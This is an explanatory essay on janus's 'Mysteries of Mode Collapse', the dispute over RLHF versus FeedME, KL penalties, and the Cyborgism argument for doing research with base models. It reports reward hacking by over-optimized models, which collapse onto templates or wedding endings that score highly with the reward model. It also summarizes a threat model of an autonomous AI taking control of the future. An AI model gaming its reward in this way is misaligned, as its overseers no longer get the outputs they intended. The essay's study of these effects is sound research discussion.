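# janus's "Mysteries of Mode Collapse" and the case for doing research with base models

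## November 2022: what janus observed in text-davinci-002

Mode collapse in a language model is a strong bias towards a few outputs when many would be acceptable. The term comes from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of model, used mostly for images, that often ends up producing the same few pictures. In November 2022, a researcher writing under the pseudonym janus applied it to text-davinci-002, a model available to developers through OpenAI's API. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) compared this model with davinci, the original GPT-3. When janus ran the same prompt many times, davinci's continuations varied widely, while those of text-davinci-002 were nearly identical. janus also reported that the sameness appeared even on prompts that were probably unlike anything OpenAI had trained the model on, that the text drifted back to the same ending after someone edited it, and that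 raising the temperature, the usual way to get more variety, did not help.

The post appeared on the forum LessWrong, whose editors included it in their curated selection. A reviewer looking back on the year's posts thought its biggest contribution was giving people a phrase for the phenomenon. More broadly, the post suggested that training a model to follow instructions changes what kind of system it is. janus attributed the change to reinforcement learning from human feedback. That explanation turned out to be wrong within the month, but the observations do not depend on it.

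### Training and sampling

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and GPT-3's vocabulary contains about 50,000 of them. To produce text, a program draws one token according to the probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next in a very large collection of existing text. The penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model had given it. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, so if a phrase continues a certain way 30% of the time, the best prediction is 30%. A model with only this training is called a base model, and it should be about as unsure as the text warrants. janus relied on this point,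 since near-certainty about one arbitrary wording is an error by the standard a base model was trained on.

A base model continues documents, which is often different from doing what a user wants. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, as a questionnaire would. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described OpenAI's remedy, which has these steps:

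1. Contractors write examples of good answers, and the model learns to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT.
2. Contractors compare outputs from the models, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which output they would pick.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards text that the reward model scores highly.

The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The last step usually includes a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. Post-training is the general term for any training that comes after next-token training. janus assumed that text-davinci-002 had gone through RLHF, but OpenAI had used a type of supervised fine-tuning that it called FeedME.

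Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability, and is calculated as −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible outputs. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, an even choice among the 101 integers from 0 to 100 has 6.7 bits, and a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has 0.08 bits. Temperature is a setting the user chooses when sampling. At temperature 1, the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and at 0 the program always picks the most likely one. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more even.

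janus came to text-davinci-002 with a great deal of practice on its predecessor, having spent hundreds of hours generating text with GPT-3, much of it fiction. Two months before the post, Scott Alexander introduced janus to a wider readership in Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* as an employee of the AI alignment start-up Conjecture whose hobby was getting GPT-3 to do interesting things. janus had also written an essay, "Simulators", which describes a base model as a system that continues any text as its source might have, with no goal of its own. On this view a prompt narrows down what sort of document is under way and leaves everything else open. Each sample fills in the open parts differently, including facts about the past that the prompt never fixed, so a second sample from the same opening should soon be a different story. text-davinci-002 was strange to janus mainly because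 it broke that expectation.

### Bugs, and a lawyer who keeps leaving

The first example is the prompt "Are bugs real?". At temperature 1, text-davinci-002 produced a series of answers, all to the effect that there was no one answer and that individuals must decide for themselves. janus's screenshots, which colour each token by its probability, show many tokens above 99%. text-davinci-002 used almost the same template to answer "Are AIs real?". davinci's answers to the bugs prompt had little in common with one another.

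One reader measured the first word of the answer and found "Yes" at 38%, "There" (the start of the template "There is no simple answer") at 36%, and "B", which always led to "Bugs are real", at 12%. janus's own plot, for a similar prompt, had put the "There is no" opening at more than 50%. Another reader repeated the measurement, also got 36%, and said the post had led them to expect about 90%. When the prompt also asked for a clear and concise answer, the model gave a straight one more than 95% of the time. So text-davinci-002 had a few stock answers to this question, and janus had shown the least sensible one. The claim about entropy still holds, because the answers had only a handful of openings, each followed by nearly fixed wording, but the model was not limited to the template, as the post had made it seem.

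janus's first guess was an ordinary one. The fine-tuning examples probably included careful answers to controversial questions, and "Are bugs real?" looks enough like such a question to set off the same response. A reader's comparison fits this guess: the template would be quite a sensible reply to "Are ghosts real?".

A second example made janus doubt it. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and a lawyer for LaMDA became involved. janus had text-davinci-002 tell this story from the lawyer's point of view as a greentext, a type of anecdote from the message board 4chan, written in short clipped lines with a narrator called "anon". In almost every sample, anon left soon after the story began. janus then restarted from a slightly later line and got essentially the same endings, except that the Google employee was now mostly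 "disappointed" or "relieved", and in one case "crestfallen".

OpenAI's contractors are unlikely to have written many greentexts about legal counsel for chatbots, let alone ones that all fizzle out. janus concluded that the collapse itself had generalised, so that fine-tuning on a modest number of instructions had narrowed the model's output even on prompts unlike those instructions. Perfectly consistent continuations now had almost no probability. janus wrote that text-davinci-002 was "not an engine for rendering consistent worlds anymore". On such prompts, janus thought it looked more like a coherent agent with a goal than like a simulator, but admitted to not knowing what this meant.

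One story is weak evidence for this. An early exit may simply be likely at that point in the text. In March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reported a rerun in which someone also left in six of ten davinci completions at temperature 0.3.

### Random numbers

Random numbers make a cleaner test because everyone can agree on the right distribution. janus prompted the models with a request for a random integer between 0 and 100 and the start of a reply, ending just before the number. Ian McKenzie, who worked with janus on a related project, plotted the probability of every integer in the range. davinci's distribution was fairly even, with a small bump at 42, while text-davinci-002's had a pronounced peak at 97.

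Across other wordings, the most likely number usually had between 10% and 70% of the probability, and for this range of integers it was mostly 97, 33 or 42. Small changes to the prompt tended to keep the same top number and reorder the ones below it, while a wholly different prompt often changed the top number. Astral Codex Ten had already shown a prompt for which 63 was the most likely number, at 36%. The ranking of the integers in text-davinci-002 seemed unrelated to the ranking in davinci, except that 42 came first in both on many prompts.

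janus noted that people are bad at picking random numbers, so a model that predicts what a person would say should be biased too. To test this explanation, janus wrote prompts in which the speaker only reports how a fair die landed. text-davinci-002 favoured the highest number on the die. A reader later tried a six-sided die and found that the model gave the six a probability of more than 73%, compared with 17% for a fair die. People's difficulty with picking random numbers does not explain that result, and it is hard to see why any contractor would have rewarded it.

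The flat distribution returned when janus formatted the prompt as a Python interpreter session in which a line of code calls for a random integer. In that format, text-davinci-002 spread its probability fairly evenly, and more evenly than davinci did. Most of the effect disappeared when the same code was placed inside a chat. Evidently the model could still represent an even spread over a hundred numbers after fine-tuning, but whether it did so depended on the format of the text.

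### Attractors

Low entropy means that the model follows one path with great confidence. janus also claimed that the model's text keeps returning to that path after someone has altered the text before it. An output that the text returns to in this way is an attractor, a term from the study of dynamical systems for a state that a system reaches from many different starting points.

The test is simple. janus set the temperature to 0, so that the same text always has the same continuation, and had text-davinci-002 answer a variant of the bugs question. The answer ended by leaving it to the individual to decide whether bugs are real. janus then changed something in the middle, deleted the rest, and let the model continue from there. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), the copy on the company's own site, prints the altered words in bold, which makes the edits easy to follow:

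- In the opening sentence janus replaced the word "there" with "bugs". The model's continuation made grammatical sense of the new word, went its own way for a while, and closed with the old thought in slightly different words.
- In the second sentence janus had some people believe in bugs because "they naively believe mere shadows to be substance". The closing sentence came out word for word as before.
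- janus tried several further edits, and the last one finally broke the pattern. The answer now suggested that bugs are probably real, and the model was as confident of these tokens as of the old ones.

The text departed from the template for as long as the inserted words required, then returned to it. janus reported finding nothing comparable in davinci, even at low temperatures.

This is the most original experiment in the post, but it is very small, consisting of a few edits to a single answer. A short answer to a yes-or-no question can end in only a few ways, and one reader objected that the middle sentences of the bugs answer had no bearing on its conclusion, so changing them was unlikely to change the ending. A longer text whose steps do lead to the result would have been a harder test. janus also retold an anecdote about an OpenAI model whose stories all turned into wedding parties,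 which would be an attractor on a much larger scale.

### Prompts that did not collapse

Many prompts produced varied completions. In one example janus included, text-davinci-002's alternative completions differed in substance, though it still gave its tokens higher probabilities than davinci typically did. Collapse was very likely on questions and instructions, the formats closest to the fine-tuning data, and on prompts that allowed the model to copy. When the prompt contained a summary, text-davinci-002 repeated it almost verbatim, while davinci did not. The greentext fits neither category, and janus acknowledged that these patterns could not predict every case.

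Examples in the prompt sometimes helped. Riley Goodside, known for his experiments with prompts, had asked GPT-3 what the letters of the alphabet look like and received descriptions that kept recombining rectangles, straight lines and curves. They were so alike that janus guessed which model he had used. janus then wrote a prompt in which each sample description took a different approach to its letter, and text-davinci-002 went on to describe further letters fairly accurately. The model had the information all along, but its stock phrases had kept it out of the earlier answers. It is unclear whether davinci would have done better from the start, because a reader who tested it could not get it to attempt the question.

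### Why a higher temperature does not undo it

People who heard janus describe this behavior often asked whether it was equivalent to lowering the temperature. If it were, raising the temperature would restore the old variety. When janus raised it to 1.4, the answers about bugs hardly changed. At 1.9 they soon became nonsense, but they still followed the template up to the first nonsensical token.

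An invented example shows how this can happen. At temperature T, the program replaces each probability p with p^(1/T), then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. Suppose that at one position in a text, one template token has a probability of 99%, nine sensible alternatives share 0.95% (roughly 0.1% each), and 50,000 tokens that would make no sense there share the remaining 0.05%.

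| Temperature | Template token | Nine sensible alternatives | 50,000 nonsense tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.95% | 0.05% |
| 1.4 | 86% | 6% | 8% |
| 1.9 | 23% | 6% | 71% |

A higher temperature raises small probabilities relative to large ones, and the smallest gain the most. At a temperature of 1.9, each nonsense token is still far less likely than each sensible one, but there are 50,000 of them, so their probabilities add up. In this example, no temperature lifts the sensible alternatives above about 8%. A single nonsense token also harms the output that follows, because it becomes part of the text the model has to continue.

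janus also considered cutting down any token with an extremely high probability and sharing out the remainder. This fails as a general method because some tokens ought to be nearly certain, such as the second half of a word whose first half is already on the page. To know which peaks to cut, one has to know what the text means. The practical cost falls on anyone who wants to draw many answers and keep the best. The page on *mode collapse* at gwern.net, the site of the writer Gwern Branwen, makes the same complaint: raising the temperature no longer yields different attempts, so choosing among attempts gains less.

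### The reply that low variety is the point

The top comment under the post came from Paul Christiano, who had worked on training language models with human feedback at OpenAI. He thought most of what janus had found was the model behaving as it should. Suppose a user asks whether a statement is true, and the model assigns it an 80% probability. A base model at temperature 1 might say yes in 80% of samples and no in the rest. An assistant should say "Probably" every time. People who used base models for practical work already turned the temperature down to get reasonable answers, and fine-tuning made that unnecessary.

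He granted that this has drawbacks. A user who picks a favourite from several drafts needs the drafts to differ. A model too weak to output "Probably" every time will output "Yes" every time, which hides its uncertainty. The fine-tuned model is also worse for anyone who wants a plausible continuation of ordinary text or to study the base model for its own sake. He thought OpenAI should offer both models.

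The random integers needed a separate explanation, because nobody wants an assistant that favors particular numbers when asked for a random one. Christiano pointed out that a reward model scores one answer at a time. It can't penalize a model for answering 97 in every conversation, because 97 is a fine answer in any single one, so training does little to make the answers evenly distributed. He estimated that learning an even distribution might take orders of magnitude more labels. His argument concerns RLHF, but a similar one applies to imitating human-written answers, since a contractor who writes an example answer to "give me a random number" has to pick a particular number.

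Christiano also disputed the inference from the greentext. He argued that if fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to stick to the answer it would give at temperature 0, variety will shrink on strange prompts as well as familiar ones, so the loss of variety doesn't require a new kind of algorithm. He compared the effect to scaling up all the logits, the raw scores from which a model's probabilities are computed.

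Multiplying every logit by a number c has the same effect as sampling at temperature 1/c, so sampling the fine-tuned model at temperature c would restore the original distribution. If fine-tuning had produced the distribution in the table by multiplying the logits by 1.9, the original model would have put 71% of its probability on nonsense, and no usable base model does that. Scaling also keeps the tokens in the same order, but janus found that the order of the integers had changed. So pure scaling can't explain the results, at least for the random numbers. Christiano himself wrote that fine-tuning obviously does something slightly more sophisticated. His suggestion is still a simpler explanation than janus's for why variety fell on so many unrelated prompts at once, and nothing in the post rules it out.

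The comparison between the two models also has weaknesses. janus chose the prompts by hand, often because they had already produced something odd, and showed screenshots of a few samples, which are less informative than a count over many prompts would have been. text-davinci-002 was the only fine-tuned model used in the new experiments, and OpenAI probably didn't make it from davinci. In a footnote, janus named code-davinci-002, a later model with additional next-token training, as the more likely parent, so some of the contrast could be a difference between two base models. janus had checked this for the random integers and found that code-davinci-002 gave much the same distribution as davinci, with a ranking just as unrelated to that of text-davinci-002. For the bugs question, the greentext and the edited answers, the only baseline in the post is davinci.

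## November 2022 to March 2023: the wrong cause and the dispute that followed

janus first published the post as "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". On 19 November 2022, less than two weeks later, janus announced in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* that, according to several credible sources, OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. janus cut "due to RLHF" from the title, put a correction at the top and left the rest alone, asking readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever the text gave RLHF as this model's training.

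janus could not remember how the assumption had hardened into a fact. For months janus had told dozens of people about odd behavior "due to RLHF", and nobody had objected. The post's acknowledgements thank people at OpenAI and Anthropic for discussions, so some of the listeners were well placed to know. janus had probably taken their silence for confirmation, and apologized for adding to a "misinformation cascade". The LessWrong editor who had curated the post added a note guessing that they would not have done so had they known.

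The misreading was easy to make. OpenAI's January 2022 announcement of the InstructGPT models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, calls RLHF the core technique behind them and presents them as the new default on the API. Only a footnote adds that the deployed models are updated versions, made from the same human feedback data by a "similar but slightly different" method. In February 2025 people were still arguing over whether this was deceit, in the LessWrong thread *OpenAI lied about SFT vs. RLHF*. One participant replied that OpenAI never explicitly lied but did little as an organization to clear up the confusion. Another challenged that person to name anyone who had read the announcement correctly at the time.

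janus withdrew only the claim about what had caused text-davinci-002's behavior. The observations stood, and janus still thought that RLHF causes mode collapse and attractors too, on the evidence of two other models. janus also explained why the wrong cause had been so convincing. Next-token training penalizes unfounded confidence, while reinforcement learning is known to reduce entropy, and the attractors looked like the product of training that judges a whole output by how it turns out.

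### FeedME

OpenAI described the actual method in its "Model index for researchers", which it has since taken down. An appendix to *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) preserves the relevant entries. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. It called this method FeedME, which *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) expands as "Feedback Made Easy". That paper also lists code-davinci-002 as the parent of text-davinci-002, as janus had guessed. OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with a reward model and PPO (proximal policy optimization), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF.

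A participant in the 2025 thread dated the index to October 2022, which would mean the answer was already public when janus was calling the method a mystery. The entry for text-davinci-003 must have been added later, because OpenAI released that model after janus's update.

Readers disagreed about how different FeedME is from reinforcement learning. One argued that repeatedly sampling from a model, rating the samples and imitating the best is a form of reinforcement learning, since it moves the model towards high ratings. Another replied that this depends on how the samples are rated. If every good enough sample gets a 7, the model never learns to do better than a typical 7, but if better samples get a 7 more often, repeated rounds will eventually leave only the best.

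The second case can narrow a model's outputs quickly. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, and raters give the top score to the first 60% of the time and to the second 40% of the time. A model that imitates the top-scored samples will give the two answers in a ratio of 60 to 40. If each new round samples from the previous round's model, the ratio grows by a factor of 1.5 each time, and after ten rounds the first answer has 98% of the probability. OpenAI never said how many rounds it ran, so this is only a possible mechanism. Still, text-davinci-002 counts against the hope that imitating highly rated outputs would preserve the variety that is lost when a model is trained to maximize a reward.

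### Copied habits

A commenter under janus's update had asked Jan Leike, who co-wrote OpenAI's announcement, which models had produced the top-rated samples. Leike answered that they came from "a mix of previously trained models", and that probably very few came from base models. If some of those earlier models had gone through RLHF and already gave the stock answers, text-davinci-002 may have learned to imitate them. RLHF would then be the original cause after all, and fine-tuning would only have passed the habits on. But Leike did not say how OpenAI had trained the earlier models. They could equally have been fine-tuned on human writing alone, or trained with earlier versions of FeedME.

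Another commenter pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could settle this with OpenAI's models, because nobody outside knew what data had gone into them. It would take new models, trained in different ways on known data. A clean version would start with four copies of one base model:

- The first copy imitates human-written answers only.
- The second imitates top-rated samples from a model that has never had reinforcement learning.
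- The third imitates top-rated samples from an RLHF model.
- The fourth goes through RLHF itself.

If only the last two collapse, the habits come from RLHF and imitation spreads them. If the first collapses as well, RLHF isn't needed to produce them. *SuperHF* (2023) showed that much of this was feasible on a small scale by training a FeedME-style model and several RLHF models from the same open base model, LLaMA-7B. In its reward comparisons, RLHF added only a little on top of FeedME. In 2025 and 2026, researchers measured variety stage by stage in open models.

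### Two models that RLHF did collapse

janus's evidence against RLHF itself came from models that had trained too long or too hard against a reward model. One was a summarizer from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI project that trained models to summarize posts from the site Reddit. The over-optimized version wrote every summary to the same template, complete with misspellings such as "postponees" and an invented word, "thoghtwise". One summary ended in "pls halp". No rater would have asked for any of this. The model had found text that the reward model scored highly, and then wrote it for every post. janus was rather impressed by how much of a request for advice the template could hold.

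The other case is an anecdote that Paul Christiano told janus. While he was at OpenAI, the team accidentally over-optimized a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment, and its stories all ended up at a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model ended the story with a section break and started an unrelated one about a wedding. As far as Christiano knew, nobody investigated further, and the team had only tried prompts from a fiction dataset.

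In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus contrasted this single attractor with text-davinci-002, where different prompts led to different stock answers, and suggested that separate attractors merge as optimization continues. Christiano had a simpler explanation that didn't require merging. The sentiment model scored the completion regardless of the prompt, and a weak judge of sentiment is probably surer about weddings than about other happy events, so one ending was best for every story. The raters for text-davinci-002 judged whether an answer met the user's request, so the best answer depended on the prompt. Both cases show that RLHF can collapse a model if someone pushes it far enough, but OpenAI would not have sold either model to customers, and they are poor evidence about RLHF in normal use.

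### The KL penalty

Christiano's point about random numbers was that a reward model scores one answer at a time and so cannot reward variety across answers. Mathematically, the expected reward is Σ π(y) r(y), where π(y) is the probability of answer y and r(y) is its reward. To maximize this sum, the model must put all its probability on the answer with the highest reward, even if a hundred others score almost as well. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse and show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that it is unavoidable when the reward is the only objective.

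In practice, RLHF usually has a second term. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, gives the objective as the expected reward minus β · KL(π‖π_ref), where

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

Here π_ref is a fixed reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the new model gives high probability to outputs that the reference model gave low probability. If the reference model gave a token 10% and the new model gives it 99%, the penalty for choosing that token is β times log 9.9, or about 2.3β.

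With this penalty, the best attainable distribution is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Suppose the reference model finds two answers equally likely, and their rewards are 1.0 and 0.9. The higher-reward answer gets 73% of the probability when β is 0.1, and more than 99.99% when β is 0.01. So the penalty prevents collapse only if β is large compared with the differences in reward.

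Under this formula, if the reward model scores the random integers 97 and 41 equally, their relative probabilities stay as they were in the reference model, so RLHF should not create a favorite number. A real reward model might score one of them slightly higher by accident, and a small β would magnify the difference. The reference model is often the supervised fine-tuned model rather than the base model, in which case the penalty would preserve any collapse that fine-tuning had already caused.

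### The rerun of March 2023

Once text-davinci-003 was available, people could compare a FeedME model with an RLHF model from the same family. Conjecture, where janus had done the original work, published the comparison on 20 March 2023 as *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. It measured collapse as a large fall in the entropy of the next token. The main comparison used four prompts. Two were janus's prompts for random integers, one a bare question and the other a chat with an AI assistant. In the two new ones, a Python session or a shell command was about to print a random number.

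text-davinci-003 did not collapse to 97 on the bare question. text-davinci-002 did collapse on both of janus's prompts, but the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy across the four prompts. On a further prompt, which asked for a number "uniformly at random", the base model had the lowest entropy. That result is weak because text-davinci-002 mostly seemed not to answer with an integer from the range.

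The first version of the post used davinci as the base model. Commenters objected that both fine-tuned models came from code-davinci-002, and janus switched to it. Most results barely changed, but the most striking one, in which the base model had by far the lowest entropy, disappeared.

The greentext experiment was not corrected in the same way, because its rerun still used davinci. Three of the four completions in which nobody left got stuck repeating themselves. The rerun's low temperature also makes the most likely ending appear even more often, so the result does not show that a base model at temperature 1 is as monotonous as text-davinci-002 was. It does fit Christiano's suggestion that fine-tuning mostly makes a model stick to its low-temperature answer.

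The post attributed the missing 97 to the KL penalty, which ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks. This explanation assumed that the penalty kept text-davinci-003 close to the base model, but OpenAI had not said which model it used as the reference. If the reference was text-davinci-002, the penalty should have helped to keep the 97. The post also argued that samples from RLHF models were unlikely to have collapsed text-davinci-002, since text-davinci-003 had not collapsed. This doesn't follow, because those samples came from earlier models, which may have behaved quite differently.

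OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, published before the post, found that post-training damaged GPT-4's calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are correct. A note in the post accepted this as a case of RLHF lowering entropy, but kept two narrower claims: that the effect was less clear-cut than LessWrong readers believed, and that nobody had a strong argument that RLHF should cause more of it than other fine-tuning. Later work is consistent with the second claim. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found the worst calibration in models trained with DPO (direct preference optimization), which learns from human comparisons without a reinforcement learning step.

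### Rhyming poems

Gwern Branwen was not persuaded. He thought janus might have been right for the wrong reasons, because the examples failed to replicate but the phenomenon was obvious to anyone who used the models. His evidence was that ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 kept writing cheerful rhyming verse even when he told them not to rhyme, and sometimes produced text denying the rhymes while continuing to rhyme. He had also recently spent a few hours on Japanese waka, a form that does not rhyme. text-davinci-002 varied its topics and even changed forms without trouble, while text-davinci-003 produced no usable poems. He suspected that raters find rhyme easy to judge and therefore reward it.

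Branwen also objected to using next-token entropy as the measurement. A model can have many acceptable choices for every next word and still always end up in the same place, just as a chess grandmaster facing a weak opponent has many winning moves. The wedding stories may have had normal entropy at each token, in which case a graph of next-token entropy would have missed what was wrong with them. He proposed measuring longer stretches of text, or using embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.

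The post's author replied that the post had never meant to call janus's results wrong, and agreed that variety is hard to measure. The author had already tried OpenAI's embeddings but gave up because they put similar completions far apart. The author also questioned whether RLHF needs special measures against collapse, recalling a remark in an Anthropic paper that the KL penalty might be irrelevant. That is hard to reconcile with the post's own explanation, which depends on the penalty. Branwen answered that OpenAI had also mixed original training data into its reinforcement learning, which has a similar effect. OpenAI had reported that this worked better than a stronger KL penalty, though its aim was to protect performance on academic tests.

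When asked whether the two models collapsed on different prompts, Branwen ranked davinci as the most varied, then text-davinci-002, then text-davinci-003. He found text-davinci-002 bland by default but easy to prompt out of its blandness. His ranking is one experienced user's impression, mostly of poems, and the rerun was mostly about integers, so both could be correct. His later page, *Generative AI mode collapse*, attributes the collapse to RLHF and instruction tuning together. It also describes the copying problem on a larger scale, with so many developers training on ChatGPT's output that models without RLHF pick up its habits.

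By then it was getting harder to check these claims against the right base model. A commenter under the March post noted that OpenAI was removing access to code-davinci-002 and apparently would not offer the GPT-4 base model through its API either. The strongest base model still available to outsiders seemed to be LLaMA, whose weights had leaked from Facebook.

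## From February 2023: cyborgism and the argument for base models in research

Three months after janus withdrew the RLHF explanation, Nicholas Kees and janus (2023) used the loss of variety as a premise in a plan for doing research. *Cyborgism* proposed that people working on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what humans intend) use base models to extend their own thinking, instead of building AI agents to do the research for them. Connor Leahy, the head of Conjecture, had coined the name. A cyborg in this sense is a person who steers a base model so closely, by choosing among its continuations and making small edits, that all the goals in the combined system are the person's own. The post attributes the loss of variety to "finetuning or RLHF", so its argument does not depend on which of the two OpenAI had used on text-davinci-002.

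### The argument

The argument for doing research with base models starts from janus's view of a base model as a simulator, which has held up well. In 2026 Anthropic described base models in much the same way, as predictive models of their training text, and credited janus among others.

A simulator makes a poor research assistant. It pursues no goal, loses coherence over long texts, has no information about its actual situation beyond the prompt, and produces erratic output. An early mistake makes later ones more likely, because the text now looks like the kind of document that contains mistakes.

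Developers try to train these traits away, but Kees and janus would keep them because they are useful to someone who already has a goal. A model with no direction of its own will follow any line of thought. It can approach a problem afresh whenever the user changes the prompt, which people find hard to do, and it will reason from an impossible premise. Erratic output is a bigger problem for a company with a public chatbot, which has to worry about the worst answers, than for a researcher who is looking for one good idea and can throw the bad ones away. Paul Christiano had already granted in his reply to janus that this use needs varied drafts.

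In this account, post-training narrows what a user can get out of the model and also makes it more like an agent, so that everything it writes reflects the preferences of one character. The evidence for this second effect is thin. According to a footnote, readers will notice the difference if they spend some time with both ChatGPT and a base model. One reader objected to the suggestion that alignment researchers can ignore the embarrassing outputs that companies train away. The reader argued that if a model writes "Men are doctors; women are nurses" without being asked to play a role, something is wrong with its picture of the world, and researchers should care about that.

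The conclusion is a division of labor in which the human supplies the goals and the base model supplies the variety.

*Cyborgism* also makes a claim about danger, and either claim could be true without the other. Kees and janus expect that, unless people coordinate to prevent it, a powerful autonomous agent will eventually take control of the future away from humanity. They see a base model's weaknesses as the pieces missing from such an agent, so they argue that anyone who repairs those weaknesses to get a better assistant also helps build the agent. They extend this argument to systems that only answer questions, which need most of the same repairs. The argument is a reason to avoid certain kinds of research, but it isn't evidence about whether a base model will have better ideas than an existing chat model.

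The danger claim came with a forecast that models would be useful only for very narrow tasks until developers made the repairs. By the time models became game-changing, an agent that threatened human existence would probably be close, so alignment researchers would have only a short time to benefit from agents.

### Loom

janus had worked out the method long before the post. In the summer of 2020 the only public way to use GPT-3 was AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, and janus was soon spending hours a day on it. The first continuation was typically far worse than the best of several, so janus kept pressing the retry button and waiting 15 seconds. Often more than one continuation deserved a sequel, but the game could not keep both. janus wrote a program that ran many games in parallel and showed up to a dozen continuations side by side. Around then, a character in one of the stories described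 a "Loom of Time" for weaving possible futures together, and janus steered the story until it produced an operating manual. After getting access to GPT-3 through the API, janus built Loom.

janus's appendix to *Cyborgism* describes the procedure:

1. Generate several continuations of the text so far. janus made fewer than five on average, but sometimes a hundred or more, stopping when one was good enough.
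2. Pick one and continue from there. Loom keeps the rest as branches of a tree, so the user can come back to them.
3. Branch again soon, usually within a paragraph.
4. Where selection isn't enough, write something, but only a little, such as half a sentence or a single word.

Continuations differ in content as well as quality, so choosing among them also steers the text. Choosing in short steps gives the reader much more control. Someone who picks from five continuations at each of 20 branching points reads 100 passages and selects one of 5²⁰ possible paths, or about 95 trillion, whereas reading 100 complete drafts gives only 100 options. However, the reader has to recognize a promising paragraph before knowing where it leads.

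The method requires varied continuations, which is one reason janus almost always used davinci or code-davinci-002. For alignment work, janus rarely asked the model a question directly. Instead, janus put an idea into a story, an instruction manual, a comment thread or a conversation between simulated alignment researchers, and watched how it developed. janus also had the model write the comments that a draft might receive on LessWrong. The largest of these trees was about 10,000 pages long, and its longest branch was about 300 pages.

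janus's own verdict was modest: GPT-3 had "not been massively directly helpful" for alignment research, because the model was too weak and the subject too hard. There had been some direct uses. The model was good at naming abstractions and at inventing elaborate proposals in the style of Paul Christiano, and it became a running joke that whatever janus's collaborator suggested, GPT had suggested weeks before. But janus thought the real gains were indirect. All those hours had led to the ideas in "Simulators", to an early understanding of why models do better when they write out their reasoning, and to an eye for strange behavior, mode collapse included.

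These gains came from studying language models closely, and noticing mode collapse required comparing a base model with a post-trained one. So the testimony supports getting to know the models more than it supports having base models generate research ideas. It is also one person's account of about six months of intensive use, and the post acknowledges that much of the evidence for cyborgism is anecdotal. janus was more positive in a forum comment, recommending code-davinci-002 for creative work and crediting it with help on "many original ideas", but warned that it takes more prompting and curation.

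### When variety pays

A made-up example shows when variety helps someone who keeps only the best output. Suppose the quality of a base model's ideas follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while a post-trained model's ideas are better on average but vary less, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The expected quality of the best idea is the mean plus the standard deviation times a factor that grows with the number of ideas. This factor is 0 for one idea, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

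| Ideas generated | Best from the base model | Best from the post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.75 |

With these numbers, the post-trained model is ahead for up to eight ideas, and the base model is ahead for nine or more. janus's usual handful would be too few for the base model to be ahead, although janus repeated the choice at every paragraph.

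The figures in the table hold only if the reader always recognizes the best idea. If the reader's ratings have a correlation of only 0.5 with true quality, the gain from selection halves. The pick from 100 ideas is then worth 1.25 for the base model and 1.38 for the post-trained model, so the base model's greater variety no longer puts it ahead. But using the same correlation for both models favors the post-trained one. Its ideas are closer together in quality, so a reader whose errors are equally large for both models will find them harder to rank. With equal errors, the correlation for the post-trained model falls to 0.17, its pick is worth 1.13, and the base model stays slightly ahead.

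The gap in average quality matters even more. If the post-trained model's mean rises to 2 and its spread stays the same, its best idea out of 100 is worth 2.75, and the base model does worse even if the reader always picks the best idea. So Kees and janus are right that variety is valuable to someone who can pick out the good ideas, but whether this favors base models depends on quantities they did not measure.

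It also depends on the subject. A team at AI Safety Camp, a research program for newcomers to the field, tried the method in 2023, mostly with code-davinci-002. They found that a lot of drift is acceptable in fiction, because an odd turn can pass for the author's choice. In a scientific paper, one false statement can lead the model to continue with more bad science. They thought technical alignment research was probably more like a scientific paper than like fiction, because few designs for a safe AI are likely to work, so extra variety mostly produces more failed designs for someone to read.

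### Objections

A person using Loom has to read everything, and so soon becomes the slowest part of the process. Readers of the post cited Amdahl's law, a formula from computing. If a machine does a fraction p of the work instantly, the whole job gets at most 1/(1 − p) times faster. Delegating half the work can at best double the speed, and delegating 90% can make it ten times faster. One reader would have been surprised if cyborgism sped up research by even 50%, and expected agents to win for that reason. Another accepted that agents would win eventually, but thought better tools could keep humans useful for longer. Kees and janus hoped more for new kinds of thinking, which Amdahl's law does not rule out, than for speed. By janus's own account, though, GPT-3 had not yet produced new kinds of thinking for alignment.

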